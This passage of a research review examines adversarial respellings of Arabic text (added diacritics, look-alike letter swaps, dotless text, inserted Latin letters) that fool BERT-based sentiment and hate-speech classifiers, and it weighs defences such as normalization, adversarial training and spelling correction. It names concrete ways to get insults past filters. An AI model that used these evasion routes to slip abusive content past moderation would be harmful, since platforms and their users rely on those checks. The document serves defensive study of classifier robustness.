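The scores that Alajmi and colleagues report are hard to interpret for other reasons. The tweets with diacritics that they used to attack multilingual BERT had an average cosine similarity of 90% and an average USE similarity of 68%. If both scores came from the same vectors, a cosine similarity of 90% would give a USE similarity of at least 86%. They must have used different vectors for the two measures, and they do not explain how they made the vectors for cosine similarity.

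The USE scale also makes weak similarity look stronger than it is. Vectors at right angles score 50% and identical ones score 100%, so 68% is only about a third of the way between them. Alajmi and colleagues conclude from a score of 61% that their paraphrases preserved the meaning, but that is less than a quarter of the way. Scores for randomly paired tweets would have been a useful comparison.

Setting a minimum similarity does not guarantee that the meaning stays the same either. In *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues (2024) replaced whole words with suggestions from AraBERT and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.80, measured with a different encoder. In two of their printed examples, the replacement changes the meaning, and the classifier's new label is reasonable for the new text. One changes "May God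 have mercy on Nadine", which suggests that she has died, to "May God protect Nadine", and the label changes from negative to positive. The other changes the first word of a hotel review from "good" to "excellent", and the predicted rating also changes from good to excellent.

### A study that asked readers

Alshahrani and colleagues also asked four native speakers of Arabic, two of them with degrees in the language, to judge 150 altered hotel reviews. The readers first rated the grammar of the original and altered reviews without knowing which were which. On average, the altered reviews scored 94.5% to 98% as high as the originals, depending on which classifier the attack had targeted. The readers then rated how similar each altered review was in meaning to its original, from 1 to 5. The averages were about 4.3 to 4.4, or 86.5% to 88.5% of the maximum.

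An average can hide serious failures. If 15% of the reviews had received the lowest rating and the rest the highest, the average would still have been 4.4. Alshahrani and colleagues also did not ask the readers to label the altered reviews. A reader might consider "good" and "excellent" similar in meaning and still think the two reviews deserve different ratings.

This test concerned replaced words, so it provides little evidence about altered spelling. Alshemali and Kalita, Alajmi and colleagues, and Alshahrani and Aksoy report no test in which people read their altered texts. Alshahrani and Aksoy had native speakers label the posts they added to their training data, but gave each altered tweet the label of its original.

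### How readers handle diacritics

Research on reading gives some indication of how people would respond to added diacritics. Hermena, Bouamama and colleagues (2021), in *Does diacritics‐based lexical disambiguation modulate word frequency, length, and predictability effects?*, tracked the eyes of 44 native speakers as they read sentences with an ambiguous word near the middle. The beginning of each sentence left the word's meaning open, and the rest required one of its less common meanings. Half the time, the word had diacritics that indicated that meaning.

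Readers looked at the word for longer when it had diacritics. In the first experiment, the average time before their eyes left the word rose from 345 to 475 milliseconds for words with common spellings and from 421 to 522 milliseconds for rarer ones. Hermena and colleagues think readers needed the extra time to suppress the more familiar meaning. Later, the marks helped readers get through the final part of the sentence about 50 milliseconds faster, out of roughly four seconds.

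People therefore notice diacritics and use them to decide which word they are reading. Correct marks should rarely change the label a person gives a text, but wrong ones, which the experiment did not test, could slow readers down more or suggest the wrong word. The experiment also put diacritics on only one word per sentence, whereas the attack by Alajmi and colleagues marked five of the six words in their printed example. The experiment's analysis included only people who had read marked words aloud with more than 80% accuracy.

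Other studies of correct diacritics have had mixed results. *Development and Relationships Between Phonological Awareness, Morphological Awareness and Word Reading* describes early studies in which diacritics improved accuracy and comprehension for both poor and skilled readers. More recent work suggests that they may improve accuracy only in the early school years and for children with reading disabilities, and that they make reading less fluent from childhood to adolescence. *Eye Movement Patterns as Indicators of Text Complexity in Arabic* notes that in early experiments, accuracy improved most among less skilled readers. None of these findings suggest that correct diacritics make ordinary text incomprehensible, even if they slow readers down.

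### How readers handle wrong or missing dots

A look-alike swap may be less subtle than it seems. Perea, Abu Mallouh and colleagues (2016), in *Do Diacritical Marks Play a Role at the Early Stages*, tested how quickly readers process consonantal dots ("diacritical marks" in the paper). They showed 27 students at Qatar University a string of letters for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for the students to report seeing it. They then showed a second string for longer, and the students had to decide whether it was an Arabic word.

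For the word صحفية ("journalist"), the hidden string was either the word itself or a version with خ or ك in place of ح. The letters ح and خ differ only by a dot, while ك has a different shape.

| Hidden string | Average time to recognise the word |
|---|---|
| Same word | 758 milliseconds |
| One letter with different dots | 777 milliseconds |
| One letter with a different shape | 775 milliseconds |

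A letter with the wrong dots helped readers no more than one with a different shape. Perea and colleagues conclude that readers process the dots very early and do not at first treat letters with the same body as interchangeable. If so, a misspelling with a look-alike letter may be no easier for readers to correct than one with another wrong letter.

However, the students were looking at single words, and the difference between the right letter and a wrong one was only about 20 milliseconds. Someone reading a whole review can use the other words as context and may overlook a wrong dot or easily correct it, but the experiment didn't measure either.

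It also did not test text with all its dots removed. Such text is harder to read in that many words become ambiguous at once, but easier in that readers know the dots are missing and can supply them, whereas a wrong dot misleads them. The posts of 2021 offer some indirect support for Rom and Bar's impression that most native speakers can follow undotted text, since people wrote them for others to read. However, those readers usually knew what the posts were about and could guess many of the words.

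## How much protection does orthographic normalization give, and what does it cost?

Applying fixed spelling rules before classification can completely undo some respellings. Deleting diacritics should reverse nearly all the damage that Alajmi and colleagues did to AraBERT by adding them, though nobody seems to have repeated the attack with that step in place. The usual rules don't undo most look-alike swaps. Deleting marks does little harm on everyday text, but merging letters makes some different words identical and can worsen the performance of a model trained on unmerged text.

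### The steps in order

A full normalizer has about six steps.

| Step | Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replace variant codes for a letter with the standard one | ﺟﻤﻴﻠﺔ | جميلة |
| 2 | Delete diacritics and tatweels | جَميـــلة | جميلة |
| 3 | Cut three or more identical characters in a row to two | جميييييلة | جمييلة |
| 4 | Change أ, إ and آ to ا | الإنسان | الانسان |
| 5 | Change ى to ي | على | علي |
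| 6 | Change ة to ه | جميلة | جميله |

The first step deals with spellings that look the same on screen but use different code points. For compatibility with older systems, Unicode includes presentation forms, an extra set of characters with a separate code point for each shape of a letter. A word typed with them looks normal but has no code point in common with the usual spelling. A standard conversion, NFKC, replaces them with ordinary letters and also joins an alif and a separate combining hamza into the single character أ. A milder conversion, NFC, does only the joining.

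NFKC has to run before deletion because some presentation forms stand for diacritics, and NFKC turns one of them into a tatweel followed by the mark for a short a. If deletion came first, both characters would stay in the text. Deletion has to come before step 3 because an attacker can put a tatweel between repeated letters so that no two identical ones are adjacent.

Even in this order, an attacker can stretch رائع ("wonderful") by mixing forms of alif, as in راأاائع. Step 3 finds no run of three identical characters, and step 4 then produces four plain alifs in a row. Running step 3 again at the end fixes this.

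### Why some of the protection is exact

The argument for accent stripping extends to a whole normalizer. Let N be the normalizer and f the classifier that receives its output. If an attacker changes x into x′ and N(x′) = N(x), then

f(N(x′)) = f(N(x))

This holds even if the attacker has the model's parameters and can test a million spellings.

The normalizer turns about 23 billion spellings of جميلة into جميله. Each of the word's five letters can have one of eight common diacritics or none, which gives 9⁵, or 59,049, versions. Multiplying this by the 194,481 ways to stretch the word and the two possible final letters, ة and ه, gives the total.

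The label can still be wrong. If the classifier mislabels the normalized original, it also mislabels all 23 billion variants. Accuracy under such an attack therefore equals accuracy on normalized clean text, which may be lower than accuracy on raw clean text if the rules remove useful information.

The rules also have to undo every change. If an attacker adds ten diacritics and swaps one letter in a way that the rules don't cover, the normalizer removes the diacritics, but the classifier still receives an altered string.

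| Change | Example | Does normalization undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Diacritics added, removed or reordered | جَميلة | Fully, if the program deletes every mark used |
| Tatweels inserted | جميـــلة | Fully |
| Presentation forms | ﺟﻤﻴﻠﺔ | Fully |
| Forms of alif exchanged | الانسان for الإنسان | Fully |
| ه for ة, or ى for ي | جميله for جميلة | Fully |
| Letters repeated | جميييلة | Partly; two copies remain |
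| Words respelled by sound or in dialect | ألصديق, هوا | Partly; the first becomes الصديق again, the second stays |
| All dots removed | حمٮله | Only where ه replaces ة or ى replaces ي |
| Look-alike letter | خميلة | No, apart from the pairs in steps 5 and 6 |
| Similar-sounding letter | حاصد for حاسد | No |
| Spaces or digits inside a word | و ق ح | No |

The rule for repeated letters is a compromise. It shortens any run of three or more copies of a letter to two, so the network has to handle one odd spelling instead of an unlimited number. Shortening runs to a single letter would undo the elongation completely, but it would also damage correct words, turning ممتع ("interesting") into متع ("pleasures") and الله ("God") into اله, which after step 4 is also the spelling of إله ("a god").

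Normalization helps with only some dialect spelling habits. In the Cairo sentences, it would remove the differences between أ and ا and between ه and ة, but not between ت and ث.

### What the toolkits do by default

Developers rarely write these rules themselves, and the common Arabic toolkits disagree about which ones to run.

| Rule | AraBERT's preprocessor | Apache Lucene | CAMeL Tools | PyArabic |
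|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicode conversion | No | Not listed | On request | On request, for joined lam-alif characters |
| Delete diacritics | Yes, eight marks | Yes | On request | On request |
| Delete tatweels | Yes | Yes | No separate normalization function | On request |
| Cut repeated letters to two | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Merge forms of alif | No | Yes | On request | On request, with other hamza letters |
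| ى to ي | No | Yes | On request | Not listed |
| ة to ه | No | Yes | On request | Not listed |

In CAMeL Tools, *camel_tools.utils.normalize* has a separate function for each letter rule, and a rule is applied only if the developer calls its function. The module's Unicode function uses NFKC by default. A separate command, *camel_dediac*, deletes diacritics. The steps listed for the general cleaning command, *camel_arclean*, cover presentation forms, digits, spaces and unusual letters but not diacritics, though a developer could easily assume that it deletes them too.

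The documentation for PyArabic, a Python library, lists three similar functions for deleting marks: strip_harakat keeps the shadda, strip_tashkeel deletes it, and strip_diacritics also deletes small letters such as the raised alif in الرحمٰن ("the Merciful"). If someone uses only strip_harakat, an attacker can still add shaddas.

AraBERT's preprocessor is the only one of the four built for a particular family of language models. It deletes diacritics and tatweels by default, according to the package's documentation, and the source code on Hugging Face shows that it does so before cutting repeated letters. Farasa, which is not itself a normalizer, runs last.

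That order protects Farasa from added marks. *Arabic Offensive Language on Twitter* (2020) describes tokenizing tweets with Farasa first, then merging letters, and mentions deleting diacritics and tatweels last. If the steps were run in that order, an added mark could make Farasa split a word in the wrong place, and deleting the mark afterwards would not rejoin the word.

The AraBERT preprocessor's rule for diacritics covers eight marks but omits the rare ninth, the raised alif. In a Qur'anic verse on QuranTree.jl's *CAMeL Tools* page, CAMeL Tools deletes this mark and QuranTree.jl keeps it. For version 0.2 and later models, AraBERT's preprocessor replaces it with a space, as it does any character outside its permitted ranges. This is worse than keeping the mark, because an attacker could split جميلة into جم and يلة by putting a raised alif above the م.

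The same rule affects other disguises. A word typed in presentation forms would disappear, because the rule would replace each letter with a space. A zero-width joiner, an invisible character that tells software to connect two letters, would split a word that looks unaltered. And فلسطين ("Palestine"), written without dots as ڡلسطٮں, would shrink to لسط, because the code rejects the dotless replacements for three of its letters. These predictions come from reading the code, and nobody seems to have tested them on a classifier. Running NFKC and deleting invisible characters beforehand would prevent the first two problems, but not the loss of the dotless letters.

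araclean, a Python package still in pre-release in 2026, makes a useful distinction between repairs that lose no information and rules that do. By default it corrects presentation forms, deletes tatweels and removes invisible characters. It deletes diacritics or merges letters only if the developer selects a profile that includes those rules. These defaults are sensible for a library of poetry. For a tweet classifier, however, they would leave the diacritics attack fully effective.

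### Dropping the dots as well

None of the six steps changes a dot on an ordinary consonant. In Alshemali and Kalita's example, the attack replaced ممتع ("interesting") with مميع, and the normalizer returns both words unchanged. Since N(x′) and N(x) differ, the argument for exact protection does not apply.

A seventh step could remove the dots from all text, including normally spelled text. Whether this would cancel the swap depends on the conversion table. Alomari and colleagues' table turns ت into ٮ and ي into ى wherever they occur, so the two words become ممٮع and ممىع, which still differ. Rom and Bar use one table for the start and middle of a word and another for the end. The first gives ت and ي the same dotless shape, so both words become ممٮع.

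With Rom and Bar's table, the normalizer would cancel any swap that changes only dots, but not a swap of ك and ل, whose strokes differ.

Removing dots makes many different words identical. Rom and Bar's examples include حبوب ("cereal") and جنوب ("south"). A worse case for sentiment analysis is رحيم ("merciful") and رجيم ("accursed"), which both become رحٮم.

Sentiment models that Alomari and colleagues trained on undotted text did as well as those trained on dotted text, so few reviews can have depended on words that differ only in their dots. A large pretrained model would need a new vocabulary and probably more training to handle undotted text. Dot changes should have no effect on a classifier trained entirely without dots, but no published attack seems to have tested look-alike swaps on one.

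### Words that become the same

When the normalizer makes two spellings identical, the classifier can no longer tell them apart. For example, عندي كرة ("I have a ball") and عندي كره ("I have hatred") both become عندي كره. If the correct labels are "neutral" and "negative", any classifier that runs after this normalizer will get at least one of them wrong.

| Word | Spelling after normalization | Other word with that spelling |
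|---|---|---|
| كرة ("ball") | كره | كره ("hatred") |
| مكتبة ("library") | مكتبه | مكتبه ("his office") |
| على ("on") | علي | علي (the name Ali) |
| قرآن ("Qur'an") | قران | قران ("marriage") |
| حمّام ("bathroom") | حمام | حمام ("pigeons") |

Suppose, as an invented example, that 90 training posts contain كرة ("ball") and 10% of them are negative, while 10 contain كره ("hatred") and 90% of them are negative. If everyone spells correctly, كره is a strong sign of a negative post. After normalization merges the two spellings, كره appears in all 100 posts, of which 9 + 9 are negative, so the negative share of posts containing it falls from 90% to 18%.

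But not everyone spells correctly. If 40% of the posts about balls already spell the word with a final ه, then 36 of them share a spelling with "hatred" before any normalization. The share of negative posts among the 46 with كره is then (3.6 + 9) ÷ 46, or 27%, and merging lowers it only to 18%. Merging loses less information when the spelling is already careless, so it suits tweets better than newspapers.

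The usual reason for merging letters is that people already interchange them in ordinary writing. *Sentiment Analysis Dataset in Moroccan Dialect* (2023) changes every ة to ه because web users sometimes write one for the other. It also deletes diacritics because people writing dialect on social media rarely use them, and mostly as decoration when they do. In *Module normalize*, Tashaphyne, a library that prepares Arabic text for searching, puts the rules for ة and ى in a function for spelling errors, separate from its function for hamza.

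Context limits the damage in longer texts. Merging ة with ه turns كرة القدم (football) into كره القدم, which could in principle mean "hatred of the foot". A network that takes neighbouring words into account should still interpret the phrase correctly, but a classifier that only adds up word scores can't use that context.

How much normalization hurts also depends on the task. Neither "on" nor "Ali" expresses an opinion, so a sentiment classifier loses almost nothing when normalization merges them. Software that looks for names, however, can no longer use spelling to tell a common name from one of the most common prepositions. A system that checks pronunciation needs diacritics that a tweet classifier can ignore. *SHAMS* (2026), a pronunciation benchmark for Levantine Arabic, merges letters but keeps every diacritic except the one for an absent vowel, because it tests the diacritics.

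### Training and use have to match

Normalization can hurt a classifier that was not trained on normalized text. Replacing ة with ه, as step 6 does, changed nearly half the predictions of Alshahrani and Alshahrani's MARBERT dialect classifier. Adding that step in front of the trained classifier would apply the same attack to every post. The exact protection would still hold, because writers could no longer change the label by choosing between the two letters, but every post would get the label of its ه version.

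Fine-tuning on normalized examples should remove most of this problem, though the original pretraining still matters. The developers of MARBERT and CAMeLBERT deleted diacritics before pretraining, so deleting them from the input makes it more like the pretraining text. Merging letters can have the opposite effect. AraBERT's preprocessor leaves ة and ى unchanged, but *Arabic Hate Speech Identification and Masking in Social Media* (2025) describes a detector that merges letters before the text reaches AraBERT. Many words then reach the model in a form that was rarer in its pretraining text than the correct spelling.

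The same detector deletes every word that contains a non-Arabic character, which could help an attacker. Someone could put one Latin letter inside an insult, and readers would still understand it, but the detector would delete it before the model received the text.

Two programs can also apply rules with the same name and produce different strings. For سؤال ("question"), PyArabic's hamza function gives سءال by default and سوال with its other setting. Alomari and colleagues also used the plain hamza for this word, but they changed the إ in الإسلام ("Islam") to ا, whereas PyArabic's default gives الءسلام. A classifier trained with one version and used with another would receive many words in unfamiliar spellings, even if both versions were described as "normalized hamza".

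A filter and the model behind it can also process different versions of the same post. Suppose a platform normalizes posts with Lucene, a widely used search library, to check them against a list of banned words, but sends the original posts to an AraBERT classifier. According to Apache Lucene's *Class ArabicNormalizer*, the normalizer merges the forms of alif, changes ة and ى, and deletes diacritics and tatweels.

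The list has to go through the same rules as the posts. Otherwise كراهية ("hatred") on the list will never match, because the program has changed the word in every post to كراهيه. *SHAMS* avoids this kind of error by normalizing both sides of each comparison.

With the list corrected, the filter is safe from changes between ة and ه, but the classifier is not, because AraBERT's preprocessor does not merge them. An insult that is missing from the list can still reach the classifier in a misleading spelling. AraBERT's preprocessor does shorten repeated letters, as in كراهييييية, but the filter's Lucene normalizer does not, so the stretched word gets past the list. Because the two normalizers can treat the same change differently, a test of one is weak evidence about the other. The simplest remedy is to normalize each post once and give both programs the result.

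### What researchers have measured

Few studies measure how individual normalization rules affect sentiment or hate-speech classification. *AlexU-AIC at Arabic Hate Speech 2022* (2022) compared hate-speech models fine-tuned with and without preprocessing and found that preprocessing improved the results. But the preprocessing combined many changes, including splitting hashtags into words, converting digits and punctuation, removing symbols, limiting repeated characters and emojis to two, and deleting every diacritic except the shadda. The improvement could have come mostly from splitting the hashtags. The comparison also used ordinary tweets, so it does not measure protection from an attack.

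A search task separates the effects of deletion and merging most clearly. *What the Query Remembers* (Zouak, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tests how well software finds a classical Arabic poem from a description or a half-remembered line. Most of the systems tested are encoders, networks that turn the query and the poems into vectors and compare them. The paper reports Recall@5, the share of queries for which the right poem is among the first five results.

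In tests on three encoders, deleting diacritics raised Recall@5 by 27 to 47 percentage points. When the rules also merged the forms of alif, ya and ta marbuta, Recall@5 fell by 1.9 to 8.9 points.

Both results fit the idea that a network does best on spellings like those in its training text. Classical poems often have many diacritics, while people usually type queries without them, so deleting diacritics makes the two look alike. It also removes marks that modern text rarely contains. Merging letters turns correct spellings into less common ones. Zouak and colleagues kept the merging rules for BM25, which scores texts by the words they share with the query and has no other way to match two spellings of a word.

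These effects may differ in size for classifiers. Tweets have few diacritics to delete, so the gain on clean tweets should be close to zero. The encoders also seem to have had no further training on merged text, while a developer can fine-tune a classifier on it. A loss of several points still justifies testing the merging rules before adding them to a hate-speech filter.

The closest measurement on text under attack comes from Alshahrani and Aksoy, who raised macro-F1 from 78 to 81 by joining spaced letters and replacing digits, neither of which a standard normalizer does. Alajmi and colleagues tried only adversarial training as a defence. Nobody seems to have rerun their diacritics attack with the diacritics deleted before classification.

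By this argument, each model should be as accurate on the attacked tweets as on the originals, provided the deletion covers every mark the attack used and runs before Farasa. If those tweets were typical of the full test set, AraBERT would score about 94% instead of 2%, and CAMeLBERT about 95% instead of 15%.

But an attacker who knows about the deletion can switch to look-alikes. The next table assumes that the attacker picks whichever attack does more harm to each model. The last column assumes that deletion makes the diacritics attack useless and does not change the look-alike results.

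| Model | Accuracy under the worse attack, no deletion | Predicted accuracy with diacritics deleted |
|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 0% | 0% |
| CAMeLBERT | 15% | 17% |
| Multilingual BERT | 45% | 48% |
| XLM-T | 65% | 73% |
| MARBERT | 86% | 86% |

Against this attacker, deletion raises XLM-T's accuracy by 8 points and the other models' by 3 or fewer. It also makes evasion harder in a way that accuracy does not measure. Added diacritics leave every letter in place, but a look-alike swap misspells a word or turns it into another one, which readers are more likely to notice or misunderstand.

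## What do adversarial training and spelling repair add?

Training on altered tweets recovered about a quarter of the accuracy that five Arabic sentiment classifiers had lost to added diacritics or look-alike letters. Spelling correctors can undo some changes that fixed rules miss, but nobody seems to have tested a general corrector as a defense for an Arabic classifier under attack. Models that take characters or bytes as input handle misspellings better in some experiments, though most of that evidence comes from other languages or tasks.

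### Training on altered examples

Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, L(f(x), y), a number that grows as the probability of the correct label y falls. Adversarial training adds an altered copy x′ of the text, keeps the label, and reduces

L(f(x), y) + L(f(x′), y)

A developer can make the altered copies once, before training, or search for new ones as the network changes. Radman and Duwairi (2024), in *Towards a robust deep learning framework for Arabic sentiment analysis*, used the second method against an attack that replaces words with synonyms. They compared training on altered texts alone with training on both altered and clean texts. They warn that a network trained only on altered texts can overfit to them, especially if an alteration makes a text look like a natural example of another class.

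Look-alike swaps carry the same risk. If a swap turns رحيم ("merciful") into رجيم ("accursed") and the training program keeps the label "positive", the network learns to classify "accursed" as positive.

Alajmi and colleagues applied adversarial training to all five of their tweet classifiers. The share of the loss recovered is the gain from this training divided by the loss the attack caused.

| Model | Diacritics: accuracy before and after training | Share of loss recovered | Look-alikes: accuracy before and after training | Share of loss recovered |
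|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 2% → 22.6% | 22% | 0% → 20.9% | 22% |
| CAMeLBERT | 15% → 30.4% | 19% | 17% → 33.9% | 22% |
| Multilingual BERT | 45% → 55.7% | 25% | 48% → 57.4% | 24% |
| XLM-T | 65% → 73.0% | 28% | 73% → 79.1% | 29% |
| MARBERT | 94% → 95.7% | 33% | 86% → 89.6% | 27% |

AraBERT gained the most points on these two attacks, but it had also lost the most. Multilingual BERT, XLM-T and MARBERT each recovered a larger share of their losses, although Alajmi and colleagues credit AraBERT with the greatest relative gains. MARBERT's gain on diacritics amounts to two tweets if the sample had 115.

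Adversarial training worked better against the other attacks. On tweets respelled by sound, CAMeLBERT recovered 46% of the performance it had lost and multilingual BERT 70%. On paraphrases, the five models recovered between 45% and 62%. AraT5 generated the paraphrases, which were the same for all five models, and its patterns may have been easy to learn. The character attacks probably varied more.

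### Why training recovers so little from added marks

Deleting the diacritics would have restored the original tweets, so a recovery of 19% to 33% is poor. The tokenizer probably explains part of the shortfall, because adversarial training changes the network but not the vocabulary. Suppose one tweet says رِواية جَميلة ("a beautiful novel") and another says رِواية مُملة ("a boring novel"). If each marked word becomes the unknown token, the network receives the same input for both tweets and will mislabel one of them no matter how long it trains. CAMeLBERT very probably has this problem, and AraBERT may have it too.

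The number of possible spellings is another obstacle. Diacritics alone allow 59,049 spellings of جميلة, and a training set of 14,700 tweets can contain very few of them. The network has to generalize from those few, while a rule that deletes diacritics covers them all.

There is more reason to use adversarial training against letter swaps than against diacritics, because no simple rule can reverse a swap. A swap such as خميلة for جميلة also leaves pieces of text that the network knows, so it could learn that a "thicket" in a book review is probably a misspelled "beautiful". But in this experiment, training recovered almost the same share of the loss from look-alike letter swaps as from diacritics. A developer who deletes diacritics first could at least use all the altered training examples for changes that deletion doesn't cover.

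### Did the models face a new attack?

Alajmi and colleagues do not explain how they made the altered training examples. They probably ran the same attack programs on training tweets, in which case the scores measure resistance to attacks the models were trained on. Alshahrani and Aksoy's retrained hate-speech detector was also tested on attacks it had been trained on. Training a model on diacritics and testing it on look-alikes would show whether the protection extends to a change missing from the training data.

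It is also unclear whether they attacked the retrained models again or reused the tweets that had fooled the originals. Reusing those tweets would exaggerate the benefit, because two training runs rarely produce identical mistakes. A second AraBERT classifier trained only on clean tweets would probably label some of the tweets that fooled the first correctly. Comparing the retrained model with such a classifier would show how much of the gain came from the altered examples.

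The low scores suggest that the attack ran a new search against the retrained model. AraBERT's 22.6% after retraining is well below guessing, as was its original 2%. A fixed set of old tweets would not easily explain such a low score unless most of them came from one class.

### When the cost is worth paying

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered tweets by roughly 1 to 2 percentage points and made training 25% to 40% longer. Let c be the loss on unaltered texts, g the gain on altered texts, and a the share of incoming texts that someone has altered. Training reduces the total number of errors when

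a > c ÷ (g + c)

With c at 1.5 points, AraBERT's gain of 20.9 points on look-alikes outweighs the loss on clean texts once about 7% of texts contain such an attack. MARBERT's gain of 3.6 points does so only at about 30%. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. A platform that considers a missed attack worse than an ordinary mistake would accept the loss at a lower attack rate.

### Guessing the intended word

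A spelling corrector works on the text before classification. One common method considers possible intended words w for a typed string s and chooses the one with the highest value of

P(w | context) × P(s | w)

The first factor measures how well the word fits the sentence, and the second measures how often people type s when they mean w. The non-word ممبع differs by one letter from both ممتع ("interesting") and مميع ("watered down"), so the second factor is similar for both. In a positive book review, the first factor should be higher for "interesting".

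A swap that produces a real word is harder to correct. Suppose people who mean رجيم ("accursed") type it correctly 98% of the time, and people who mean رحيم ("merciful") type رجيم by accident 0.1% of the time. The corrector will change رجيم to رحيم only if the context makes "merciful" more than 980 times as likely as "accursed". A fixed religious phrase might reach that ratio, but "he is a ... man" almost certainly would not.

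The once-in-a-thousand estimate is for accidental swaps, but an attacker makes the swap on purpose. A developer could raise the estimate to one in ten, which lowers the required ratio to 9.8. The corrector would then undo more attacks, but it would also change some real insults into compliments.

Older Arabic spelling correctors often corrected a word only if an earlier program had flagged it as an error. A program that flags only words missing from a dictionary would miss رجيم. *Arabic Spelling Correction using Supervised Learning* (2014) reports a system that found corrections for about 60% of the errors in its development data. The paper leaves errors that form real words for future work.

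Newer correctors process whole sentences. *AraSpell* (2024) trained its networks on more than 6.9 million sentences, created by a program that inserted errors into correct text. A developer could train a corrector specifically for look-alike swaps by inserting them in the same way.

### How good are current correctors?

*STAGEET* (Lou and Akef, 2026) divides correction into four steps: spacing, letter-level spelling, grammar and word choice, and punctuation. The spacing step can join or split words, and the spelling step corrects common letter errors, such as those involving hamza and ta marbuta (ة). On the development set of QALB-2014, a standard collection of Arabic writing errors, the version with a separate network for each step had 85.9% precision and 64.4% recall, compared with 79.7% and 67.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

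Lou and Akef's main measure is F0.5, which gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

Lou and Akef's system scored 80.5 and GPT-4o 76.9. Researchers favour precision because unnecessary corrections can do more harm than errors left in place. For every 100 corrections a text needs, their system makes about 64, and it also makes about 11 changes that aren't in the reference. Those figures include punctuation and grammar, so they don't measure how many look-alike swaps it would repair.

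Merging letters makes كرة ("ball") and كره ("hatred") identical, while a corrector tries to restore the correct spelling from the context. The classifier then receives standard spelling, which should suit a model such as AraBERT that was trained mainly on edited text.

But a corrector can be vulnerable to the same attacks as the classifier. Lou and Akef built their corrector on AraBERT v0.2, so a spelling that disrupts AraBERT's tokenizer could also disrupt the correction. Deleting diacritics and tatweels before correction would stop the easiest attacks. An attacker who can query the whole system could still search for a swap that the corrector misses or changes into the wrong word.

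### Converting dialect to a common spelling

Most spelling correctors are designed for text meant to be in standard Arabic. For dialect, a program can convert the text to CODA, the common spelling convention. The conversion keeps the sentence in dialect but would, for example, change the Beirut spelling أهوة ("coffee") to قهوة.

Alhafni and colleagues trained AraT5 to convert dialectal Arabic to CODA, a conventional spelling system, using 7,000 sentence pairs from Beirut, Cairo, Doha, Rabat and Tunis. Their best version first identifies the dialect and adds a short phrase in that dialect to the input, such as "in Cairo we say". On the test sentences, it reached a precision of 88.4%, a recall of 79.0% and an F0.5 of 86.3. On the development data, the best system reduced the word error rate relative to CODA from 26.8% without conversion to 5.7%.

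The system's mistakes could be a problem for a classifier. Alhafni and colleagues examined 100 of the 471 errors in the development output. They judged 46 to be plausible dialect spellings that broke the convention and would probably do little harm, but 28 were invented rewrites. Some of these resembled the original word, such as ديقة where the reference has دقيقة ("minute"). If the sample was typical, the system produced about 130 such rewrites in 1,500 sentences. It might do worse on abusive tweets, since its training sentences include polite requests for food and drink.

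*Enhancing Text Editing for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) tests one editing method on both standard Arabic and dialect, so a platform might not need a separate type of corrector for each.

### The missing test before classification

*A review of sentiment analysis research in Arabic language* (2020) lists spelling checks and dialect replacement among the usual steps for preparing text. The studies of spelling correction measure whether a program makes the right edits, but not whether a classifier then gives the right label. Alhafni and colleagues name sentiment analysis as a use they did not test.

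The closest evidence is Rom and Bar's experiment, in which restoring missing dots recovered 91% of the lost sentiment score. Their method also suggests a defence against look-alike swaps. Let N remove every dot from a text and R restore the dots from context. If x′ differs from x only in its dots, then N(x′) = N(x), and therefore

f(R(N(x′))) = f(R(N(x)))

The attacker could no longer change the label by moving dots, and the classifier would still receive dotted text. The 2.3 points of sentiment F1 that Rom and Bar did not recover are a reasonable estimate of the loss on clean tweets. Nobody seems to have tested this defence against an attack. It would not stop swaps that change a letter's basic shape, and R would sometimes turn a genuine "accursed" into "merciful".

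### Models that start from characters

CharacterBERT replaces BERT's word pieces with a small network that builds one vector for each word from its characters, so a misspelled word doesn't become an unknown token just because it is missing from the vocabulary. Riabi, Sagot and Seddah (2021), in *Can Character-based Language Models Improve Downstream Task Performance*, trained a CharacterBERT model on 99,000 sentences of North African Arabic in Latin letters, where spelling varies a lot. For example, "why" can be written wa3lach, w3alh or 3alach.

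With one standard fine-tuning method, CharacterBERT identified the part of speech of 81.2% of words, compared with 80.5% for multilingual BERT. Further training on the same 99,000 sentences raised multilingual BERT's score to 84.6%. The test had only 140 sentences, and Riabi and colleagues caution that this makes the results hard to interpret. It also included no Arabic letters, so it did not directly measure the effects of dots, diacritics or tatweels.

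The French experiments give the best evidence that CharacterBERT can work with less training. A CharacterBERT model trained for fewer than 20,000 steps tagged social media text about as accurately as a French BERT-type model trained for 200,000 steps on more than twice as much text. *Enriching the NArabizi Treebank* (2023) describes a newer CharacterBERT for North African Arabic and a collection of texts labelled for offensive language. Its experiments test language models on grammar and named entities, but the offensive-language labels would make a classification test possible.

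In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models and their Evaluation for Arabic Natural Language Understanding*, Ghaddar, Wu and colleagues (2022) built Char-JABER for Arabic script by adding a character-based vector to the word-piece vectors of JABER, an Arabic BERT-type model. On hidden test sets, macro-F1 rose from 79.6 to 83.5 for hate speech and from 91.4 to 92.3 for offensive language. They report that the change adds few parameters and no computational overhead.

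These gains were measured on ordinary tweets, not attacked ones. In principle, swapping one letter in جميلة would change only one of the five characters used to compute the added vector. But the word pieces could still change completely, so the added vector might offset only part of the damage.

### Models that start from bytes

ByT5 is a language model that processes bytes instead of using a learned vocabulary of words. *ByT5* (2021) compares it with mT5, a similar multilingual model that uses word pieces, on text with several kinds of artificial noise. ByT5 lost less accuracy than mT5, whether or not the models had trained on the noise. Its accuracy still fell sharply on capital letters separated by spaces when it had not trained on them, so a byte model may still miss insults spelled with spaces, such as و ق ح.

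In a more controlled comparison, *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 language models with the same design and sources of training text but different tokenizers. They then tested the models on about 5,000 questions, many with altered spelling or formatting. The model with ByT5's byte tokenizer was among the most robust, as was the one with TokenMonster, an unusual tokenizer that looks ahead before deciding where to split text. The languages included Farsi, which uses the Arabic script and has optional diacritics, but not Arabic.

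The main drawback of byte models is that they turn text into longer sequences. With the same budget of 100 billion tokens, the byte model of Altıntaş and colleagues processed about 100 GB of text, while the model with Google's Gemma 2 tokenizer processed 471 GB. The problem is worse for Arabic than for English because each Arabic character takes two or three bytes, while each English character takes one (*Fine-Tashkeel*, 2023).

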